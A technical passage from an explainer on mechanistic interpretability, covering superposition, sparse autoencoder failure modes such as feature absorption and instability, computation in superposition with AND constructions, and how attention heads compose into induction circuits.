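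The two cases predict very different curves for language. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so a model that simply dropped rare tokens would improve very slowly with width. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, to the formula:

loss = C/m^a + constant

The constant covers whatever doesn't depend on model size, including the unpredictability of text. The measured exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the 1 that strong superposition predicts. Doubling the width therefore cuts the first term by 47% instead of the predicted 50%. Published results for another family, the Chinchilla models, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

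The match is suggestive, but wider models are usually also deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the part of the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite an earlier theory in which many units do the same job with independent noise. This theory predicts a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition, but they think it applies mainly to models that are large relative to their task.

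They took their direct measurements on the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. They treated each token as a feature and found that the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, although random directions would also give 1/m. The result shows that the model spreads its tokens out well, but it is weaker evidence of how many abstract features the middle layers hold.

### Other explanations for polysemantic neurons

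Rotated features aren't the only way for a neuron to become polysemantic without superposition. The network may also compute with combinations that look odd from outside. To multiply x and y, for example, a network can use the identity:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Neurons that help compute (x + y)² respond when either number is large, so they look polysemantic even though the network represents only two quantities. A neuron may also track a single property that researchers haven't recognised. For example, one that responds to passports, wedding vows and tax returns might seem to have three meanings when it tracks only whether something is legally binding.

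It is also possible to make the reverse mistake and take a combination of features, each with its own neuron, for a single feature in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe might need three neurons to detect living female footballers because the model has one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. They did find neurons for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive and for particular sports. A probe doing better with several neurons than with one is therefore not enough to show that a feature is in superposition.

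At least one transformer seems to work without superposition. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) studied PatchTST, which cuts a series of measurements into short segments and treats them as tokens to forecast later values. A version with one layer and a residual stream of only 16 to 128 dimensions came close to the published results of deeper versions on most standard benchmarks. Yıldırım trained SAEs on its MLP neurons, replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstructions, and measured how much the forecasts deteriorated. If the neurons held many overlapping features, a dictionary four times as wide as the layer should preserve the forecasts much better than a dictionary half as wide as the layer. Across eight datasets and four forecasting horizons, the average difference was 0.214%.

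This fits the theory rather well, since simple linear models already do well on these benchmarks and there may be few features to represent. Yıldırım claims only that good forecasts don't require superposition, and doesn't rule it out in other forecasting models or other parts of this one. The experiment also depends on the quality of the SAEs. Multiplying any of the ten most active latents by five barely changed the forecasts, which could mean the model has no such features or that the SAE failed to find them.

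The same experiment shows that the number of active latents is a poor measure of how many are useful. On seven of the eight datasets, at least 93% of the latents in the widest dictionary were active at some point, even though the extra latents contributed almost nothing to the forecasts.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers widen a dictionary, a general latent often splits into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for mathematics may be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. In one SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found two latents for words that start with L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. This kind of splitting inflates the number of latents but does little harm, because a researcher can recognise both and add them together.

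Chanin and colleagues also identified a more troublesome version, which they call absorption. Let w₁ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and w₂ its direction for the word "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. "Short" always starts with S, so w₂ never appears without w₁. Now give an SAE two latents with the following encoder and decoder vectors, where δ is a number between 0 and 1:

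e₁ = w₁ − δw₂, d₁ = w₁
e₂ = w₂, d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

For a word such as "sun", h = w₁. The latents are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and the reconstruction is w₁, as it should be. For "short", h = w₁ + w₂, and the latents are z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1. The reconstruction is again exact, whatever the value of δ:

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

At δ = 0, each latent represents one feature. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", and the "short" latent supplies both directions. The latents on "short" sum to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at δ = 1. Even if each latent is multiplied by the length of its direction, as in the loss for Claude 3 Sonnet, the penalty on "short" falls from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1.

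Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with this structure, and it learned the fully absorbed solution. The data had four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space, so superposition did not cause the failure. The failure came from the penalty and from one feature always accompanying another.

In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a separate latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for the letter S as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of its direction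 that lay along the probe.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Absorption can mislead researchers because the main latent looks reliable. Someone who inspects the texts where it is most active will see only words that start with S, and will have no reason to suspect that it fails to activate on some other S-words. A latent for deception could similarly miss some cases of deception.

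### Instability and leftover error

If an SAE found the model's own features, retraining it from a different random starting point should give much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on several models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. TopK SAEs were less stable than SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

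Later work makes the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and were mostly rare latents that responded to superficial patterns in the text. As a group, though, they occupied similar subspaces from run to run. For instance, two SAEs can represent variation within the same plane using different directions.

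An SAE's error, the part of an activation it fails to reconstruct, also has structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Neither result would hold if the error were random noise. Some of the error may come from features missing from the dictionary, but the part that a linear function can't predict may have a different origin. Choosing the latents' values more carefully for each input reduced that part only slightly.

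### Features with more than one dimension

SAEs also assume that each feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need a plane or a larger subspace. A feature with several coordinates may still split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude could be two features if they vary independently, and a set of dog breeds could be many features that never occur together. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in either of these ways.

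The researchers searched for such features with SAEs. An SAE that represented a circle with two directions would often need both latents active at once. The sparsity penalty is lower if the SAE instead places many directions around the circle and activates only one or a few of them at each point. They therefore grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles.

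The researchers then tested whether models use the circles. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation vector. But GPT-2 also had the circle and got only 8 of 49 problems right, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

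The circle may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between the days represent times. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little support for this. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for an event, whereas a push of the same size out of the plane could shift it by an hour or two. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

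Seven separate points could also be seven ordinary features whose directions lie near one plane, which can happen when a network exploits correlations between words. The same evidence is therefore consistent with one feature or seven, which is another reason not to count features by counting latents. Both descriptions are compatible with superposition. Engels and colleagues propose a version of the superposition hypothesis in which an activation is a sum of many sparse features, each with its own low-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces overlap only slightly.

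### Comparison with random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one per feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%.

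In an easier version, where all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which sets the average number of active latents rather than the number on each input, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The TopK result shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features. These features were in superposition by design, so an SAE's failure to recover features from a language model is not evidence that the model lacks superposition. It isn't evidence that the model has superposition either, because SAEs in the absorption experiment failed on features that didn't overlap at all.

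For real models there is no answer key, and researchers rely on indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had partly random components. In one version, training could change each dictionary direction only as long as its cosine similarity to a random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. In harsher versions, either the dictionary directions or the encoder vectors stayed fixed at their random values. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, their main comparison gave these scores:

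| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written description predicts a latent's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe that reads few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small gaps are a serious problem for the measures, though a similarity of 0.8 leaves more room for learning than it may seem to. A direction can keep that similarity to its starting point and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fixing the dictionary completely hurt the results more, lowering the explained variance to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to between 0.57 and 0.62. But the probe still reached 0.70 in one comparison,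 the same score as the ordinary SAE. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept such as "positive review" by chance.

A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the model learned. Yıldırım cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs produce interpretable latents even from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general, and suggest random versions as a standard comparison. An SAE that clearly outperformed its random versions would be better evidence that training had found real features.

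## Can a network compute with features that share neurons?

A layer computes a feature when it produces a value that was not there before, such as whether two other features are both present, whereas storing a feature only requires keeping its value readable for later layers. An MLP needs its neurons' activation function to compute an AND like this, because sums and matrix multiplications alone can't produce one. If a layer computes more features than it has neurons, each neuron has to take part in several computations. Researchers call this computation in superposition.

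### A network that computes absolute values

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer to output the absolute value of each input feature:

h = ReLU(W₁f)
r = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution.

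With 100 features and 40 neurons, the same solution would cover only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the network shared neurons between features and approximated more of the absolute values. The most important features tended to have their own neurons. Many shared neurons had a large weight on one feature and small weights on others, so someone who looked only at their strongest activations would think they had one meaning.

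In one of these networks, the researchers worked out how two neurons cooperate to limit the damage from sharing. The first reads two features with very unequal weights, such as 2 and −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2:

a = ReLU(2f₁ − f₂/2)
contribution to output 1 = a/2
contribution to output 2 = 2a

If only feature 2 is active, with a value of −1, then a = 1/2. Output 2 correctly receives 1, but output 1 receives 1/4 instead of 0. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then a = 2. Output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives 4 instead of 0. Weights of equal size would have caused an error of 1 in both cases, so the unequal weights reduce one error and increase the other.

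The second neuron cancels the large error because it is active when feature 1 is positive and has a strong negative weight on output 2. If it contributes −5, output 2 adds up to −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. This causes an error when both features are active. With f₁ = 1 and f₂ = −1, the first neuron contributes 5 to output 2, the second cancels all of it, and the output is 0 instead of 1. This rarely happens if features are sparse.

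### Computing the AND of every pair

A single neuron can compute the AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, because ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair this way would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed how to do this task, which they call universal AND, with far fewer neurons when few inputs are 1 at once.

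The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. Every connection has a weight of 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron's output is the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, one averages the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

Take 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and let each possible connection exist with probability 0.1. On average, 100 neurons connect to both input 1 and input 2. About 10 of those 100 also connect to input 3, and about one connects to both input 3 and input 4. The average readings for "1 and 2" are then:

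| Active inputs | Reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.1 | 1 |

Rounding gives the right answer every time. The layer computes 50 times as many ANDs as it has neurons, and each neuron helps compute nearly 5,000 of them.

The largest errors in the table are equal to the connection probability p, which suggests making p smaller. But a pair shares only about mp² neurons, and if that number is too low, the average becomes unreliable. Hänni and colleagues chose p = (log n)²/√m, so that each pair shares about (log n)⁴ neurons. For a fixed limit on the number of active inputs, they proved that every reading is within ε of the correct answer if the width is about:

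m = (log n)⁸ / ε²

This grows more slowly than any power of n, but the eighth power of a logarithm is still very large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues work out that for a million inputs, with logarithms to base 2, it is about 25 billion. An error of at most 0.2 multiplies that by 25, to about 620 billion neurons, which is more than the 500 billion needed to give each pair its own. Natural logarithms would reduce the total to about 33 billion. The theorem doesn't specify the base or the constant in front, so it describes how the width grows but not how wide a practical layer must be. The width is large partly because the guarantee has to cover every set of three inputs, and some sets share many more neurons than the averages in the table.

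The inputs in this example each have their own coordinate. In a transformer they would probably be in superposition already, so the layer would first have to read them approximately, and each neuron would add up the reading errors of all the inputs it connects to. A second theorem puts the width for this case at about √n/ε², multiplied by powers of log n. (The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, n^(2/3).)

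Errors can also build up from layer to layer. If two features are barely separable, so that some inputs with a feature lie arbitrarily close to inputs without it, there may be no MLP layer that makes their AND separable. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate between computing layers and layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. As weak evidence that real models do something similar, they cite the finding that small changes to an activation vector in GPT-2 small barely affect the output.

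### Why computing takes more width than storing

If a fixed number of features are active at once, a layer can store n Boolean features in a number of dimensions proportional to log n. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that computing n outputs takes far more neurons than this when the network must be able to learn any task in a large family.

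One of their families consists of all the ways to rearrange n features. There are n! rearrangements, and the same architecture must be able to perform each of them with suitable weights. Two different rearrangements can't have the same weights, because the network would then behave identically on both. B bits can specify at most 2ᴮ sets of weights, so the weights need at least log₂(n!) bits, which is roughly n log₂ n. If the network has a fixed number of m-by-m matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, it holds a number of bits proportional to m². The width must therefore be at least of the order of:

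√(n log n)

For a million features, log₂(n!) is about 18.5 million bits. A single square matrix with 8 bits per weight would need a width of about 1,520 to hold them.

The second family consists of ordered lists of n different ANDs, where each list specifies which pair of inputs belongs to which output. The same bound applies, under these conditions:

- One architecture must cover the whole family, and only its weights may change from task to task. A network built for one particular task may be much smaller.
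- The outputs come in a specified order. If any order will do, the bound on the number of bits is weaker.
- The step from bits to width assumes square matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.
- The network may make mistakes on a fixed share of inputs below one half. As Shi and colleagues point out, this share refers only to inputs that activate exactly one of the listed pairs. On a short list, a network that always output zero would be right about most other pairs.

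The bound doesn't depend on the activation function, and it holds even if no more than two inputs are ever active. Universal AND produces far more outputs for its width without violating the bound, because the set of ANDs is always the same and the layer's weights don't have to encode which ones to compute.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach the bound. When at most two inputs are active, a width of about √n log n is enough to compute any list of ANDs without error, and the output can feed directly into another such network. For inputs that appear in only a few ANDs, Adler and Shavit give each output its own random set of neurons and send both of its inputs there. Universal AND instead gives each input a random set of neurons. The required width grows exponentially with the number of active inputs allowed.

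Under these assumptions, doubling a layer's width roughly squares the number of features it can store but multiplies the number of outputs it can compute by slightly less than four. The number of weights therefore predicts how many features a network can compute better than its width does.

### What training finds for pairwise ANDs

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND, mostly with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and exactly three active inputs at a time. The networks solved the task by connecting every neuron to every input, rather than with sparse random connections. Each neuron used only two different weights, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in a seemingly random pattern.

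For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their weights. Leaving out the other inputs and using a bias of 0.05, their outputs are:

| Weights on inputs 1 and 2 | Neither active | Only 1 | Only 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

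Adding the first two rows, subtracting the last two and multiplying the result by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The other active inputs add noise, but the readout reduces it by averaging over many neurons in each group.

This dense solution uses the whole layer for every AND, while the sparse construction uses only the few neurons that a pair of inputs shares. Newgas estimates that the variance of the dense readout falls in proportion to 1/m as the layer's width m grows. In the corresponding formula for the sparse construction, the variance falls only about as fast as 1/√m. However, the dense variance grows faster with the number of active inputs. When ten or more of 100 inputs were active, training began to settle on poor solutions, such as outputting 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

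Two choices made training easier in this experiment. The inputs were not in superposition, and Newgas weighted the loss so that the rare cases where both inputs were active counted as much as the common cases where neither was. Other trained networks are closer to the sparse constructions. Shi and colleagues report that Adler and others found signs that small networks trained on fixed lists of ANDs use a separate set of neurons for each output.

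### 100 functions on 50 neurons

Researchers disagreed over whether training another small network produced computation in superposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built the network for *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. The network has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1, and it should output fᵢ + ReLU(fᵢ) for each input fᵢ. A fixed random matrix places the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which carries them past the neurons to the output. The neurons therefore only have to compute ReLU(fᵢ).

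The obvious solution gives 50 functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The average of ReLU(f)² over the range from −1 to 1 is 1/6, so ignoring half the functions gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature. The trained network had a lower loss, and it seemed to compute all 100 functions with 50 neurons by spreading each function over several neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. The 100 random directions overlap slightly, so the stream mixes interference from the other inputs into each output, and the neurons have to subtract it. Their real target is therefore:

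y = ReLU(f) + Mf

The matrix M contains the corrections for this mixing. A shared neuron inevitably adds traces of one input to another's output. Here the target also included such traces, so the network could reduce its error by matching them.

The researchers then varied M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without mixing, so the mixing did more than help training find a better solution. A random M worked about as well as the original, and the advantage grew with the size of its entries up to about 0.03. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that matter most in M. These results are good evidence that the loss advantage depended on the mixing. They don't fully explain the network, though, because weights that the researchers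 derived from M alone beat the obvious solution but didn't match the trained network.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(f). With the usual squared error, the network learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. They compared it with two solutions that don't share neurons, and both had more than 25 times its loss. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.

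Raising errors to a higher power penalizes concentrating them in a few places more heavily. Compare an error of 1 on one output with errors of 0.4 on ten outputs. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.6, so concentrating the error gives a lower total. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.256, so spreading it gives a lower total. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave evenly spread errors.

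In the network the researchers analysed, each feature had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. The input weights were about 0.34 within a feature's code and −0.02 outside it. The output weights were close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the standard matrix for undoing a matrix multiplication as closely as possible. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature's code, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

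They also rebuilt the network from the codes and three numbers: an input weight inside the code, one outside it and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 13% higher than the original's. Their own hand-designed codes did about as well, as long as the overlaps between codes were small, so the particular codes that training found don't seem to matter much. The original network's outputs averaged about 81% of their correct size, because shrinking all the outputs also shrinks the interference in the inactive ones.

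These results are strong evidence that this network computes in superposition. The codes resemble the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' construction, although the features here have continuous values. The implications for language models are less clear, since they are trained on the probability they give to the next token rather than on squared or fourth-power errors. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, used a loss closely related to that of language models and found similar codes. Gibson's network receives a small set of tokens and must give each of them equal probability and all other tokens none. It learned to assign each token a random-looking set of neurons and to favour tokens whose whole set was active. Occasionally, the input tokens together activated all the neurons of another token, which the network then wrongly included. Gibson did not fully explain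 the network's accuracy and stresses that there is no evidence that language models use this method.

### Why a readable AND may be unused

Even in an untrained layer, the AND of two inputs can be read from the neurons' outputs. Suppose each input weight is 1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss, and there is no bias. For a given pair of inputs, the neurons fall into two groups, those whose two weights have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. If only one of the two inputs is active, half the neurons in each group output 1 and the rest output 0, so the group averages are equal. If both are active, half the same-sign neurons output 2 and all the others output 0. The difference between the averages is therefore 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise.

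Hänni and colleagues proved that this also works with ordinary random weights when other inputs are active, as long as the layer is wide enough to average out the noise from those inputs. For a fixed number of active inputs, the required width is again about 1/ε² times powers of log n. The random weights and the ReLU produce all these ANDs without training, and a readout can be built to extract any one of them.

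A linear probe that finds "the text is in French and mentions a city" in a language model may therefore have found a combination that the model never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why, as Samuel Marks observed, probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts (whether exactly one of two concepts is present) from language models. They are similarly cautious about features that SAEs find. If the model uses an AND, some later layer's weights must read it, and changing its value while leaving the two original features alone should change what the model does next.

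## How do attention heads and layers combine into a circuit?

An attention head can use the output of a head in an earlier layer only by reading it from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues worked out the ways this can happen in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, mostly by studying small transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Such a model is linear except in how it computes attention weights, so one can multiply its matrices together and inspect the result.

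### Where a head looks and what it copies

Besides V and O, which determine what it reads and writes, each head has matrices Q and K that produce its queries and keys. The score for how strongly position i attends to position j is, up to scale:

(Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights. Q and K affect the model only through the product QᵀK, and V and O only through the product OV. The QK product determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV product determines what the head copies from each position it attends to.

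The separation between a head's QK and OV parts can cause visible mistakes. In a one-layer model, suppose one head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK part makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV part raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models.

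Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head uses 64, so two heads can easily have no effect on each other. They combine when the later head reads from directions that the earlier one writes to.

### Query, key and value composition

Let the subscript 1 on a matrix mark the earlier head and 2 the later one. Suppose the earlier head, working at position i, puts nearly all its weight on one position, whose stream is yᵢ. It adds O₁V₁yᵢ to the stream xᵢ. The later head's score between positions i and j then becomes:

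(xᵢ + O₁V₁yᵢ)ᵀ Q₂ᵀK₂ (xⱼ + O₁V₁yⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives separate terms for the earlier head's effect on the query and on the key. (There is also a term for both at once.) If the later head attends to position j, it copies O₂V₂(xⱼ + O₁V₁yⱼ), which again includes the earlier head's output. The later head can therefore use that output in three ways:

| Composition | Matrix product | What the earlier head changes |
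|---|---|---|
| Query | (O₁V₁)ᵀQ₂ᵀK₂ | What the later head looks for |
| Key | Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁ | Which positions match |
| Value | O₂V₂O₁V₁ | What the later head copies |

With value composition, the second head passes on information that the first head has already moved. If each copies from the previous position, together they copy from two positions back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. They found that these pairs had little effect in the two-layer model they studied most closely, but suspected that the pairs matter more in larger models.

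"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures how strongly two heads compose by multiplying one matrix from each head (QᵀK or OV), then dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. A matrix's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The paper then subtracts the value expected for random matrices. Its original diagram showed only key composition, all of it with a single first-layer head, because a software bug had hidden the other connections. The corrected diagram still shows that connection, but it also shows two second-layer heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

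### The induction head

The second-layer heads in that model were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "A B … A", an induction head raises the probability of B. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer to copy each token's identity to the next position.

Take the sequence A, B, C, A, preceded by a marker for the start of the text. Write e_A for the embedding of A, and so on. At the position of B, the previous-token head attends to A and adds O₁V₁e_A, so the stream there now holds both "this is B" and "the token before was A". At the last position, the induction head forms a query from A. Its score for the position of B contains the key-composition term:

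e_Aᵀ(Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁)e_A

In a trained induction head, this matrix product acts as a test of whether two tokens are the same. Suppose it gives 5 if they are and 0 if they aren't, and ignore the other terms:

| Token | Token before it, as copied by the first head | Score | Attention weight from the final A |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
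| A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The induction head therefore attends to B, the token that followed A last time. Its OV part copies B, meaning that multiplying O₂V₂e_B by the unembedding matrix gives B the largest logit. These steps don't depend on which tokens A and B are, and Elhage and colleagues found that the heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head in the first layer can't do this the same way, because each of its keys depends only on the token at that position and not on the one before.

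The weights also fit this explanation. If a head copies tokens, the matrix that maps attended tokens to output logits should have mostly positive eigenvalues, meaning that groups of tokens raise their own logits. The QK matrix that matches tokens should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. This is strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some attended tokens.

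### How induction heads form in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers over the course of training. A head counted as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised the logit of that attended token. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

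The models also became much better at using context in the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. The drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. On the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

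Timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at each position with the key at the previous position, so that a single layer could match on the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models learned to use context, which they barely did without it, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from context. They had no ablations for their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

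The timing depends heavily on how a model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens before induction heads appear, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the length of each:

tokens ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

This gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Induction heads never formed when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short sequences rarely repeat a pair of tokens.

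More direct evidence comes from transplanting the circuit. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained a 12-layer model on 100 million words of English, then replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output matrix and trained it on new text. After 30 million words, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 70.9, against 88.4 for a model that started from random weights. They then tested how much of this advantage came from the induction circuit:

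| Starting weights | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| Random, plus the trained first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| Random, plus the trained first layer and six other heads from the same layers | 37% |
| Trained, with the first layer and the six circuit heads randomised | 6% |
| Random, plus an induction circuit built by hand | 102% |

The first layer matters because its MLP adds a constant vector to the residual stream, which the previous-token head uses to attend by position alone. The circuit in this model is therefore larger than the two-head version. Its location also varies between training runs. When Fittschen and colleagues trained three models from the same randomly initialized layers, but with new embeddings and a different data order, the three had no induction heads in common.

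The advantage shrank once the randomly initialised model formed its own induction heads. This is consistent with induction heads helping a model early on as it learns to use context, but it doesn't show that they account for most of what a finished model does with its prompt. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes learning from a few worked examples in the prompt mainly to a different set of heads.

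### Two-step induction

Some tasks need two lookups in a row. In "B C … A B … A", the first lookup leads from A to B and the second from B to C, so the answer is C. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with five attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs on this task.

They wrote each model's weights as a combination of 1,428 directions, each standing for a simple operation such as "attend to the previous position". They then repeatedly removed the direction whose loss did the least harm, until any further removal would have pushed the error above a set limit. Four of the surviving directions in each model were the expected ones. In the second model they work as follows:

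1. The layer 1 head copies each token to the position after it.
2. At the B in "A B", the layer 2 head finds the token that followed the earlier B and copies C there.
3. At the final A, the layer 3 head finds the position after the earlier A, which is that same B, and copies the C that layer 2 left there.
4. The output matrix reads this C as the prediction.

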